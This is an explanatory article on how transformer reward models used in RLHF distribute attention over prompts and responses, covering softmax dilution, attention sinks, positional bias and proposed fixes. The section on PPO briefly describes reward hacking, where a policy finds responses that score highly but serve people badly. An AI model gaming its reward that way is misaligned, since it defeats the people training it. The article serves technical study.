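# Attention dilution in reward models: how preference models weigh long prompts and responses

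## How does a reward model turn a prompt and a response into one score?

A reward model is a neural network that scores how well a response answers a prompt. The prompt here means everything before the response, including earlier conversation turns and any documents. Developers use reward models to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model then learns to write responses that earn high scores.

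Most reward models are transformers, the same kind of network as the language models they help to train. A transformer combines information from different parts of its input through attention, which gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a share of a fixed total. Attention dilution is the drop in the relevant tokens' share as the number of tokens grows. *Lost in the Context* (Dou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation* (Zang, 2025) argue that reward models distribute their attention badly and that this makes their scores worse. Length is only one possible reason. A reward model may also have learned to judge the response without considering the prompt, which can happen even when the prompt is ten words long.

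### The preference pair

RLHF usually has three stages (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*). Developers first fine-tune a language model on demonstrations of good answers. They then train the reward model on human comparisons. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to earn high reward.

The second stage uses preference pairs. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes each sample as a prompt and two model-generated responses. A crowdworker marks the more helpful or more harmless response, which is labeled "chosen", and the other is labeled "rejected". Many studies of reward models use the HH-RLHF dataset, which comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Dou and Zang both trained on it in their studies of attention.

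Human preference labels are noisy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that training labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A reward model that matched every label would be fitting noise.

In one pair from Zang, a customer writes that order #123, placed yesterday, has not arrived and that the tracking page still shows "Shipped". The chosen response apologises, confirms a delay, reports that the company has contacted the carrier and promises an update within 24 hours. The rejected response disclaims responsibility for logistics, sends the customer to the app, and adds that the order's status is "shipped". A reward model would need the prompt to detect that this last remark repeats what the customer just wrote. But it could rank the pair correctly on tone alone, because the rejected response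 is obviously curt even without the prompt.

### One sequence, one number

The reward model receives the prompt and a single response as one sequence. Both Dou and colleagues and Zang order this sequence as a start token, the prompt, a separator token, the response and an end token. The order complaint therefore produces two sequences, which share the customer's message and differ after the separator.

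The network that processes the sequence usually starts life as an ordinary language model. A language model keeps a vector, or hidden state, for every token, and each layer of the network updates these vectors. Normally a final layer converts the last vectors into predictions of the next token. Developers remove that layer and put a linear layer in its place, which multiplies a hidden state by a learned vector and returns one number:

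$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h_{\text{last}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $w$ the learned vector and $h_{\text{last}}$ the hidden state of the final token after the last layer. The final token, normally the end token, is the readout token. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that the standard recipe discards the outputs at all other tokens, in training and in use. The word "Shipped" in the customer's message can affect the score only if information about it reaches $h_{\text{last}}$, and attention is the only part of the network that moves information between tokens.

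### Attention and the causal mask

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the form of attention that reward models still use. Each token's hidden state yields three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update token $i$, the network compares its query with the keys of the tokens available to it and takes a weighted average of their values:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{a_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j$$

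The first quantity, $a_{ij}$, is the attention logit. It can be positive or negative, and it depends only on one query and one key. The divisor contains $d_k$, the number of dimensions in the key vectors, because dot products tend to grow with that number, and very large ones make the gradient of the softmax (the middle formula) almost zero, which hinders learning. The second quantity, $w_{ij}$, is the attention weight. It lies between 0 and 1, and the weights for each query sum to 1, so each weight depends on all the logits for that query. If the logit of "Shipped" rises and every other logit rises by the same amount, its weight doesn't change. Dou and colleagues use "attention score" for the logit in their formulas and "normalized attention score" for shares in their charts, so the two are easy to confuse.

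The sums run only over $m \le i$ and $j \le i$ because of the causal mask. Most language models and reward models are decoder-only transformers, in which each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. The mask enforces this by setting the logits of later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero.

*Introduction to Transformers* (2023) shows a matrix of logits for four tokens under such a mask. Suppose the first two tokens are the prompt, the third is the response and the fourth is the readout token. Applying the softmax to each row gives the weights below, with the logits in brackets.

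| Attending token | Prompt token 1 | Prompt token 2 | Response token | Readout token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt token 1 | 1.00 (2) | masked | masked | masked |
| Prompt token 2 | 0.29 (0) | 0.71 (0.9) | masked | masked |
| Response token | 0.22 (0.2) | 0.41 (0.8) | 0.37 (0.7) | masked |
| Readout token | 0.05 (0.3) | 0.11 (1) | 0.05 (0.3) | 0.79 (3) |

The first token's weight on itself is always 1, because it has no other token to attend to. The readout token can attend to the whole sequence, but only 0.16 of its weight goes to the two prompt tokens because its own logit is so much higher. A gap of 2 between two logits makes one weight about 7.4 times the other. Since the weights must sum to 1 even where no token is informative, trained networks often put a large share on a first token or separator with little meaning, called an attention sink.

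Because of the mask, prompt tokens never attend to the response, so the network computes the same hidden states for the customer's complaint whichever reply follows. It can compare the reply with the complaint only at the response tokens and the readout token. Causal attention lets each token attend to preceding tokens but not to later ones, so Zang has the direction backwards in writing that it prevents interaction with preceding tokens.

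A real network repeats this operation across dozens of layers, each with several attention heads that run in parallel and have their own learned queries, keys and values. Information about "Shipped" can therefore reach the readout token directly, or it can pass into the reply's tokens first and reach the readout token in a later layer. So a small attention weight from the readout token to the prompt is, by itself, weak evidence that the prompt had no influence on the score.

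### Learning from the gap between two scores

Nobody tells the reward model what number a response deserves. The training data contain only comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects them to scores. It makes the probability that a person prefers the chosen response $y_w$ to the rejected response $y_l$ depend on the difference between their scores:

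$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Training lowers the loss by raising the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

Suppose the apologetic reply scores 2.0 and the curt one 1.0. The gap is 1, so the model's preference probability is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores were equal, the probability would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69. If they were reversed, the probability would fall to 0.27 and the loss would rise to 1.31. The gradient also grows as the ranking gets worse, because it carries a factor of one minus the probability, which is 0.27 for the correct ranking, 0.5 for the tie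 and 0.73 for the wrong ranking. A pair ranked wrongly by a wide margin therefore produces a larger gradient than a pair with similar scores, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) is not quite right to describe these gradients as largest for pairs with similar scores.

The reward model processes each reply in a separate pass, so no token of one reply attends to a token of the other. The two replies are compared only when one score is subtracted from the other. Processing them separately saves a lot of computation. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and nine responses yield 36 comparisons from only nine passes through the reward model.

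The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 give the same loss as 2.0 and 1.0, and any part of the score that depends only on the prompt cancels out. A single score therefore has no absolute meaning. In *Rufus-Air*, a training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran one reward model over several public preference datasets. Chosen responses in HH-RLHF averaged −4.23 and rejected ones −8.41, while even the rejected responses in a dataset of Chatbot Arena votes averaged 12.08. Chang and colleagues warn against ranking the datasets by these numbers because the scores have no shared zero.

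### From the score to the policy

*Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) lists two ways a trained reward model can steer a language model. The simpler is best-of-N selection, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes N responses to the customer, the reward model scores each one, and the system returns the response with the highest score.

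The other way is reinforcement learning, and the classic algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy generates a response, and the reward model gives the whole response one score. A second network, the value function, estimates how much reward to expect at each token. The advantage is the outcome minus that estimate. PPO makes tokens more likely if their advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

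PPO also limits the size of each step. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it clips the ratio between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that wrote the response to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage started at a probability of 10%, PPO stops pushing that probability up once it passes 12%. Developers also commonly subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from the fine-tuned model it started from.

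The penalty is used because the reward model only approximates human judgment. Miao and colleagues describe how a policy under continued training can find responses that score highly but serve people badly, a failure known as reward hacking. This can happen when the reward model ignores the prompt. If the score does not depend on whether the reply takes account of "Shipped", the policy gets no reward for doing so.

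### Discriminative and generative reward models

The model described so far is discriminative because it outputs a number through a linear layer. A generative reward model instead writes its judgment in words, often with an explanation. *RRC* (2026) treats these as the two main types in use. A discriminative model compresses everything into one readout token in a single pass, whereas a generative model attends to the prompt again for each token of its judgment. It can also restate the customer's complaint before grading the reply, but generating the text takes time.

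Generative models have not displaced the older discriminative design. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained discriminative models on 26 million curated preference pairs using only the Bradley-Terry loss. The 8-billion-parameter version built on Qwen3 averaged 79.3 across seven benchmarks, against 70.4 for GPT-4o and 70.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet acting as judges. The comparison comes from the developers, and both judges date from 2024. A 32-billion-parameter generative model also scored slightly higher on one benchmark, 83.9 to 82.6. Still, the result shows that the plain design can perform well when its training data is carefully curated.

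Chang and colleagues (2026) use the same 8-billion-parameter model to supply the reward in the final stage of their recipe. That stage trains the policy with GRPO on 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF. GRPO is a variant of PPO that drops the value function and compares each response with others to the same prompt. On Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult open-ended requests, the policy's win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing.

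However, the recipe uses the discriminative model only in this last stage. For the earlier instruction-following stage, Chang and colleagues used a language-model judge with a rubric. They found instruction-following prompts unsuitable for the final stage because the reward model could not reliably assess whether a response met complex constraints. They did not examine the reward model's attention, so the cause could be its attention, the training data or the difficulty of the task.

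Dou and colleagues distinguish two ways attention itself might be at fault. Attention is "insufficient" when the reward model gives only a small share of it to the prompt as a whole, and "distracted" when the model attends to irrelevant segments of the prompt instead of those that bear on the response's quality.

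## Why does attention thin out as the input gets longer?

Length alone can leave the prompt with too little attention. The attention weights for each query sum to 1, so every added token reduces the weight on the tokens already there. How much the relevant tokens lose depends on how far their logits exceed those of the other tokens.

### One relevant token among many

Suppose the readout token gives "Shipped" a logit that exceeds those of $n$ other tokens by $d$, and that the other tokens' logits are all equal. Since only the gap matters, set the others to 0 and "Shipped" to $d$. The weight on "Shipped" is then

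$$w = \frac{e^{d}}{e^{d} + n}$$

With $d = 5$, $e^d$ is about 148, which means "Shipped" counts for as much as 148 ordinary tokens. That is plenty among 100 competitors and very little among 10,000. Solving the formula for $d$ gives the gap that holds the weight at a chosen level:

$$d = \ln n + \ln\frac{w}{1-w}$$

| Competing tokens | Weight when the gap is 5 | Gap needed for a weight of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
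| 100 | 0.60 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 7.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 11.9 |

The required logit gap grows with the logarithm of length. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) presents this result as a lemma. Each tenfold increase in length adds 2.3 to the gap, and each doubling adds 0.7. This growth is slow, but nothing in the attention formula widens the gap to match, because a logit, including its divisor $\sqrt{d_k}$, does not depend on the number of competing tokens.

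The relevant text is usually longer than one token. If 20 tokens each have a gap of 5, their combined weight among 10,000 others is 0.23, compared with 0.015 for one such token. Dilution therefore depends on the ratio of relevant to irrelevant text, and a long document that is relevant throughout may not dilute attention.

A long response can also dilute attention to a short prompt. *LaPA$^2$* (2025), a study of text generation, calculates how much attention a fixed-length prefix loses as the text grows. If logits follow the same distribution at every position, the prefix's expected share of attention equals its share of the total length. A 100-token prompt would get half of the readout token's attention when followed by a 100-token response, and a tenth when followed by a 900-token one. Real logits vary with content and position, so this is only a baseline.

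### Why softmax attention must eventually disperse

Attention can thin out this way even when the competitors' logits differ. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that every softmax weight shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ if the logits stay between fixed bounds. No weight can exceed $e^{\delta}/n$, where $\delta$ is the spread between the highest and lowest logit.

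They then showed that the bounds exist in an ordinary transformer. A finite vocabulary gives a finite set of input vectors. The feedforward layers are continuous functions and attention only averages vectors, so the hidden states stay in a bounded region however long the input is. Queries, keys and their dot products are therefore bounded too. For any threshold, there is an input length beyond which every attention weight in every head falls below it.

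The proof does not establish whether that length is a thousand tokens or a trillion. The length depends on the spread. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, Veličković and colleagues measured an average spread of 5.7 across the heads of Gemma 2B, a small Google model from 2024, with a range from 2.3 to 14.8. If these are the logits that enter the softmax, dilution already constrains typical heads at this length. A head with the average spread could give any single token at most about 7% of its attention, though the head with the largest spread could still give one token more than 99%.

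They also trained a model with a single attention head to find the largest item in a set of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16, 89.7% on sets of 128, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. A model with one head can't find the answer any other way, so these figures show dilution at its worst.

### Attention sinks

Low weight on the prompt can also come from an attention sink, even in a short input. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found sinks while trying to save memory, as they report in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. When they let Llama-2-13B attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens of a book, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, rose to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 brought it down to 5.40. Perplexity was still only 5.60 when they replaced the first four tokens with line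 breaks, so those tokens could hardly have mattered because of their meaning.

One explanation for attention sinks is that attention weights must sum to one, and that sinks form at the first tokens because the causal mask leaves those tokens available to every later one. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) adds that the first token's value vector is unusually small, so a head can contribute very little to the hidden state by attending mostly to that token.

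Attention sinks are common. Gu and colleagues found that 99% of heads in Llama 3 8B put, on average, more than 30% of their attention on the first token in sequences of 64 tokens. The figure was almost the same for the chat version, so instruction tuning had not removed the sinks. Reward models built from such language models probably inherit them.

A sink reduces attention to the relevant token mainly when the input is short, while dilution grows with length. Suppose a sink's logit exceeds those of ordinary tokens by 7 and that of "Shipped" exceeds them by 5. With 100 ordinary tokens, the sink takes 0.82 of the attention and cuts the weight on "Shipped" from 0.60 to 0.11. With 10,000 ordinary tokens, the sink gets only 0.10 and barely changes the weight on "Shipped", which is already down to 0.015 without it. If a measurement finds little attention on a prompt of a few hundred tokens, a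 sink is a more likely explanation than dilution.

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) treats attention on the sink as attention lost to the user's text. It cites a 15-billion-parameter model that gave its first token 46.7% of its attention. Adding a gate, which lets each head scale down its own output, reduced that to 4.8% and raised the score on a long-context benchmark at 128,000 tokens from 31.7 to 58.8. This suggests that the sink does some harm, although a gate changes more than the sink. But a head that has nothing to contribute loses nothing by attending to a nearly empty token. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that some tasks, in which the right output depends on whether a trigger is present, require a sink.

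### Preference for the start and the end

Position also affects logits. Some transformers subtract from each logit a penalty that grows with the distance between the two tokens, and others rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Either method can shrink the gap between a relevant token's logit and those of its competitors. If distance lowers the gap for "Shipped" from 5 to 3 in a prompt with 1,000 competitors, its weight falls from 0.13 to 0.02.

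*FocuSFT* (2026), a study of fine-tuning on long inputs, describes a U-shaped pattern in which tokens near the beginning and end get more attention whether or not they are relevant. Accuracy follows a similar curve. Rizwan and colleagues report that language models answer best when the evidence is at either end of the input and worst when it is in the middle, and that large models usually do better with evidence at the end than at the beginning.

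In a reward model, the readout token comes straight after the response, so a bias toward recent text would favour the response over the prompt. Text in the middle of the sequence, such as the later pages of a document that the customer pasted in before asking a question, would be most at risk of getting too little attention. This is an inference from language models, and reward models could behave differently after preference training.

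Sinks and positional preference are easy to confuse because both favour the start of the input. Rizwan and colleagues trained four models with about a million parameters each and found that the two varied independently. Gating did not remove the sink in these models as it had in the larger one, so their results may not carry over to models of normal size. *FocuSFT* reports that, on one 4,096-token conversation, a conventionally fine-tuned model gave only 13.5% of its attention to the content of the context, while most of the rest went to a sink. The paper's method raised the share to 41.4% at the same length, so length alone cannot explain the original figure.

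### Distractors that resemble the relevant passage

Competing tokens with higher logits take more attention. Suppose the conversation contains "Shipped" among 100 ordinary tokens, plus ten mentions of other orders whose logits are only 0.5 lower than that of "Shipped". Each mention takes as much attention as about 90 ordinary tokens. Together, the ten mentions cut the weight on "Shipped" from 0.60 to 0.13, about the same as adding 900 ordinary tokens.

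Similar tokens are also harder to suppress. If the network doubles every logit, the ordinary tokens lose nearly all their weight, but the ten mentions still hold almost 0.79 between them. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, turned this observation into a general rule. They count the tokens $N(t)$ whose logits lie within $t$ of the highest and define

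$$\Lambda = \max_{t>0} \frac{\ln N(t)}{t}$$

As the input gets longer, the multiplier on the logits has to grow at the same rate as $\Lambda$. If it grows more slowly, attention fails to separate the top tokens, and if it grows faster, attention collapses onto a single token. For $n$ equal competitors at a gap of 5, $\Lambda$ is about $\ln n / 5$, which matches the logarithm in the first calculation. Ten near-copies at a gap of 0.5 raise $\Lambda$ to 4.8, about five times its value for 100 tokens at a gap of 5. A short prompt with many similar passages can therefore require a larger multiplier than a long prompt on mixed subjects.

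In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested dilution on inputs of up to about a million tokens. They trained BlockSearch, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, to read a collection of documents and name the one that answers a query. It picked the right document 95.8% of the time from 500 documents in MS MARCO, a search dataset, but only 0.2% of the time from 10,000. In one late layer, the correct document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The size of the output fell by only 36%, so the layer was still passing on a strong signal, but from the wrong documents.

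Positional preference cannot explain this, because the design restarts the position count at each document. Distractors can explain much of it. The collection included 24 deliberately similar documents for each query, and larger samples contained more of them. A conventional retriever, which scores each document separately and so has no softmax across documents, also fell, from 95.5% to 20.2%. The effects of distractors and dilution are easier to separate on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that need several facts, where the conventional retriever fell from 99.0% to 79.5% and BlockSearch from 97.0% to 0.5%. Even there, dilution may not be the only cause. Gollapudi and colleagues looked more closely at MS MARCO and found that the correct document's own logit declined as the collection grew. BlockSearch had also trained on only 256 documents at a time.

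### What works against dilution inside the network

One sharply focused head can be enough, because each head has its own attention total. A head that finds "Shipped" doesn't share that total with one that attends to punctuation. Gollapudi and colleagues found that with 5,000 documents, at least one head in the late layer ranked the correct document first for 33% of queries, whereas the heads' combined scores did so for only 6%. (A results table in the paper lists nearly 100% for the single-head measure, which contradicts the text.) A correct ranking helps only if the correct document also receives enough weight, and the weights had shrunk.

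Training can also make logits sharper, but because most transformers normalise hidden states before computing queries and keys, this requires larger weights in the query and key matrices. Veličković and colleagues warn that larger weights encourage overfitting and can give the wrong token the highest logit.

Relay through intermediate tokens may matter more in practice. Under the causal mask, a token near the start of the sequence has few earlier tokens to attend to, so its attention is diluted little. The tokens just after "Shipped" can therefore pick up its content, and later tokens can attend to any of them. If 50 tokens carry the information and each has a gap of 5, their combined weight among 10,000 others is 0.43, compared with 0.015 for the original token alone. This process can repeat across several layers.

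None of the experiments above isolates relay, and BlockSearch suppresses most of it because its documents cannot attend to one another, so no information passes between them. BlockSearch's collapse may therefore overstate the problem for a reward model with ordinary causal attention. Relay doesn't remove the mathematical limit, which applies to every layer, but it can increase the length at which the limit starts to matter.

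### Changing the softmax

If the required gap grows with the logarithm of length, the obvious remedy is to multiply the logits by that logarithm. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies them by $s \ln n$, where $s$ is a number that the model learns for each head. The weight on one relevant token among $n$ equal competitors becomes

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + n^{\,1 - sd}}$$

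When the gap $d$ exceeds $1/s$, the exponent is negative and the weight rises with length. For $s = 0.43$, this threshold is about 2.3. With a gap of 5, the weight is 0.995 among 100 competitors and above 0.999 among 10,000. With a gap of 2, which is below the threshold, the weight still falls from 0.34 to 0.22 over the same range.

Nakanishi trained models with 162 million parameters on sequences of 1,024 tokens and tested them on retrieving a seven-digit number from longer texts. Scalable-Softmax kept retrieval fairly accurate up to about ten times the training length, where the standard model failed. The comparison somewhat favors Scalable-Softmax because Nakanishi also changed a setting of the position encoding by a factor of 50 without retraining, which hurt the standard model even on short inputs. Still, *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) reports that Scalable-Softmax improved retrieval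 on long inputs with almost all the position encodings it compared. *TabICLv2* (2026) discusses the same scaling for a model of tabular data, where the number of rows corresponds to length.

Scalable-Softmax only partly solved the problem on BlockSearch. With 10,000 documents, it raised accuracy from 0.2% to about 17% on MS MARCO and from 0.5% to 56.8% on HotpotQA. It increased the correct document's weight in the late layer tenfold, but only to 0.019. Limiting the later layers to the 256 most promising documents worked better, reaching 18.8% on MS MARCO and 78.5% on HotpotQA. Adding an artificial sink barely helped, as expected, because a constant in the denominator cannot offset thousands of competing terms.

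Researchers disagree about whether the logarithm is the right multiplier. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, proved that it is right for a simplified model, where less scaling makes all the tokens collapse towards one direction and more scaling stops them interacting. But Hayase and Karakida found that Qwen-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, predicted text beyond its training length best when the multiplier grew as the logarithm raised to a power between 2 and 2.5. In a small model that learned its own multiplier, the power was about 0.4 or 0.5. Their theory attributes the difference to the number of close competitors. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that heads within one model also need different scaling, which Nakanishi partly addresses by using a separate $s$ for each head.

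Other proposals adjust sharpness by content or replace the softmax:

- Adaptive temperature sharpens a head's attention when it is too evenly spread. In the task of finding the largest item, Veličković and colleagues raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% on sets of 1,024, a reliable but small gain.
- Sparse attention gives tokens with low logits a weight of exactly zero, so adding irrelevant text need not change the other weights. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that such attention can stay focused at any length.
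- Sigmoid attention scores each token independently and drops the fixed total. Gu and colleagues found no sinks in models of up to a billion parameters that used it.
- Differential attention computes two softmax distributions and subtracts one from the other, which cancels weight that both give to irrelevant tokens. If both are already diluted, the difference is small as well. With a gap of 5 and 10,000 competitors, subtracting a flat distribution removes nearly all the background but leaves "Shipped" at about 0.0145. Veličković and colleagues doubt for this reason that the method avoids dilution.

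Some large models already avoid softmax in most layers. Kimi K3, which accepts a million tokens, uses linear attention with a fixed-size memory in 69 of its 93 layers and gated attention in the others. Rizwan and colleagues point out that the model's developers published benchmark scores at that length but no measurements of attention sinks.

None of these experiments involved a reward model. Nakanishi tested retrieval, as did Gollapudi and colleagues, while Veličković and colleagues tested set problems and algorithms. Nakanishi's retrofitting results are still relevant because developers normally start a reward model from a finished language model. When Nakanishi switched a model to Scalable-Softmax after pretraining, it retrieved better than the standard model but much worse than one trained with Scalable-Softmax from the start. Switching for the last eighth of pretraining helped only slightly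 more. A developer who wants length-scaled attention in a reward model would therefore probably do better to choose a base model that already has it than to add it during preference training.

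## Where does the attention of trained reward models go?

In the reward models that researchers have examined, most of the attention goes to the start token and the separator. The prompt as a whole usually gets at least as much attention as the response. Dou and colleagues nevertheless say that the prompt gets too little. Whether they are right depends on what the prompt's share is compared with, and on whether attention weights show which parts of the input a reward model uses.

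### Special tokens, prompt and response

Dou and colleagues averaged their reward model's attention over the HH-RLHF validation set. They divided each prompt into five segments of equal length and grouped the layers into sets of four. In each row of their chart, the five segments add up to the prompt's total share of attention.

| Layers | Start token | Separator | Whole prompt | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
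| 1–4 | 36% | 30% | 22% | 13% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 40% | 5% | 6% |
| 9–12 | 44% | 37% | 10% | 9% |
| 13–16 | 45% | 37% | 12% | 7% |
| 17–20 | 44% | 37% | 13% | 7% |
| 21–24 | 36% | 31% | 22% | 11% |
| 25–28 | 33% | 27% | 20% | 20% |

The two special tokens together get between 60% and 89% of the attention. Averaged over the layers, they get 75%, the prompt 15% and the response 10%. The prompt gets more than the response in five of the seven layer groups, the same in one, and one percentage point less in layers 5 to 8. Individual inputs can differ from this pattern; in the example that opens the paper, the prompt gets 9% and the response 17%.

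The start token's share is about what would be expected from the base model, given the attention sinks that Gu and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B. Dou and colleagues did not chart the base model, so their results do not show whether preference training changed anything.

Some details of the chart are unclear. It probably shows the readout token's attention, because the formulas in the paper use that token's query. However, it has no column for the token's attention to itself. The chart also stops at layer 28, but the stated base model, Llama-3.1-8B, has 32 layers. Either the last four layers are missing or the chart comes from a different model.

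Missing layers could matter because much of a reward model's preference can form late in the network. In *reward-lens*, a software library for examining the inside of reward models, Nadaf (2026) multiplied the readout token's hidden state after each layer by the vector that produces the final score, which gives a provisional score at every depth. In a Skywork reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between the chosen and rejected responses didn't reach half its final size until around layer 29, about 90% of the way through.

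A second chart from Dou and colleagues does cover all 32 layers. It uses examples from RMB, a reward model benchmark that is out-of-distribution for this model. The special tokens receive 71–78% of the attention, the prompt 11–19% and the response 10–15%. The last four layers resemble the others. AttnRM, their method for training a reward model to attend to the prompt, raised the prompt's share to 25–41%. The increase came from the special tokens' share, and the response's share also rose slightly.

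### What "insufficient" could mean

The prompt gets more attention than the response on average, 15% compared with 10%, but it may still get too little for its length. At those shares, a prompt token gets less attention than a response token whenever the prompt is more than one and a half times as long as the response. Dou and colleagues do not report the lengths, but HH-RLHF prompts include earlier conversation turns, so many of them probably exceed that ratio.

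With a prompt of 300 tokens and a response of 75, each prompt token would get 0.05% of the attention and each response token 0.13%. The prompt would make up 80% of the text but get only 60% of the attention that goes to text. The start token would get 41% of all attention, 820 times as much as a single prompt token.

A low share per token may be reasonable, because much of a long conversation has no bearing on the latest reply. In the HH-RLHF chart, the last fifth of the prompt gets about a third of the prompt's attention and the middle gets the least. Dou and colleagues also had GPT-4o label which parts of each prompt mattered for judging the responses, and those parts were more common near the end. Some of the concentration at the end may therefore be appropriate. Showing that attention is "distracted" would require comparing attention with relevance within the same prompt, which a chart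 averaged by position cannot do.

The special tokens also take attention away from the response, which gets only a tenth of the total. We might expect a reward model that had learned to judge the response alone to give it more. Dilution by length also fits poorly, because most of the attention the prompt loses goes to two tokens that appear in every input, however short. Attention sinks fit the averages best, though the averages do not rule out a smaller contribution from the other causes.

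### Correct and incorrect judgments

Dou and colleagues report that their reward model gives the prompt more attention when it judges correctly, but the charts they present as evidence do not support this. The two charts, one for correct judgments on RMB and one for incorrect ones, divide each prompt into ten segments, and the ten shares in every row add up to about 1. The charts therefore show only how attention is distributed within the prompt. The prompt's total share of attention could be 5% or 50% in either case.

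They do show a difference in distribution:

| Part of the prompt | Correct judgments | Incorrect judgments |
|---|---|---|
| First two tenths | 26% | 17% |
| Third tenth | 8% | 12% |
| Sixth tenth | 14% | 9% |
| Last tenth | 16% | 20% |

These are averages over the layers. For the first two tenths, the difference is largest in layers 5 to 8, 37% against 16%, and it has disappeared by layer 21. Attention to the opening of a conversation might help the model judge. Or the two groups may contain different kinds of prompts, with the easier pairs happening to draw attention to the opening. The charts compare different prompts and give no measure of variation, so they can't distinguish these explanations.

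Zang ran a related analysis on the HH-RLHF test set. He divided each sequence of prompt and response into ten stages and plotted the cumulative attention at the end of each stage. It grew steadily in sequences that the reward model classified correctly and jumped in the late stages of those it got wrong. Zang concludes that wrong judgments come from too much focus on later tokens, at the expense of the prompt.

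The stages make this hard to interpret because the response fills the last two if the prompt has 300 tokens and the response 75, but the last five if both have 100. If the separator takes a third of the attention, as in the charts from Dou and colleagues, and Zang's totals include it, the curve must jump by about a third at the stage that contains it. That stage comes late when the response is short, so late jumps might simply mean that the model made more mistakes on short responses.

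On its own, the causal mask shifts attention toward earlier tokens, though Zang attributes the focus on later tokens to it. If each of 100 tokens spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, the first ten tokens receive 33% of all the attention and the last ten receive 0.6%. The mask doesn't bias the readout token toward the end either, because that token can attend to the entire sequence. A bias toward recent text would have to come from the position encoding or from training.

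Another chart in Zang compares a reward model that correctly ranked the replies to the complaint about order #123 with one that did not. For the successful model, the chart shows large negative values between conflicting words in the two replies, such as "expedited" and "wait". These values cannot be attention weights that the model used, because attention weights are never negative and the model processes each reply separately. They must have been calculated afterwards, perhaps from queries and keys, so they cannot explain how either model reached its scores.

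### Attention compared with gradients

A gradient measures how much an output would change if one quantity inside the network changed slightly. It offers a second way to estimate which tokens matter. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a study of reward models on long inputs, compared gradients with attention on a synthetic task in which the context contains facts that support the answer and others that interfere with it.

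Their attention measure counts how many of the tokens in these facts rank among the $k$ most attended tokens for a given head. Their gradient measure multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, and adds up the absolute values over the heads:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_h \left| w_{h,ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_{h,ij}} \right|$$

Here $w_{h,ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ in head $h$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the correct answer. Some tokens with high gradient scores got little attention, while irrelevant text got a lot.

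For example, the formula gives a score of 0.1 to a token with a weight of 0.002 and a gradient of 50, but only 0.004 to a sink with a weight of 0.4 and a gradient of 0.01. The token scores 25 times higher than the sink with 1/200 of the attention.

Tang and colleagues infer that the model answers wrongly because it attends to the wrong tokens. One could just as well infer that attention is a poor guide to which tokens influence the answer. Their gradient measure also has weaknesses. It uses the loss on the correct answer, so it identifies the tokens where a change in attention would make that answer more or less likely. These may not be the tokens that led the model to the answer it gave.

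They also call the measure "integrated gradients", but the formula doesn't average the gradient along a path from a neutral baseline to the actual input, which is the step that gives the method its name. A gradient taken at a single point can be close to zero for an important token if the output has levelled off. Finally, the measures track a model that writes its answer token by token, so the result may not carry over to a discriminative reward model with a single readout token.

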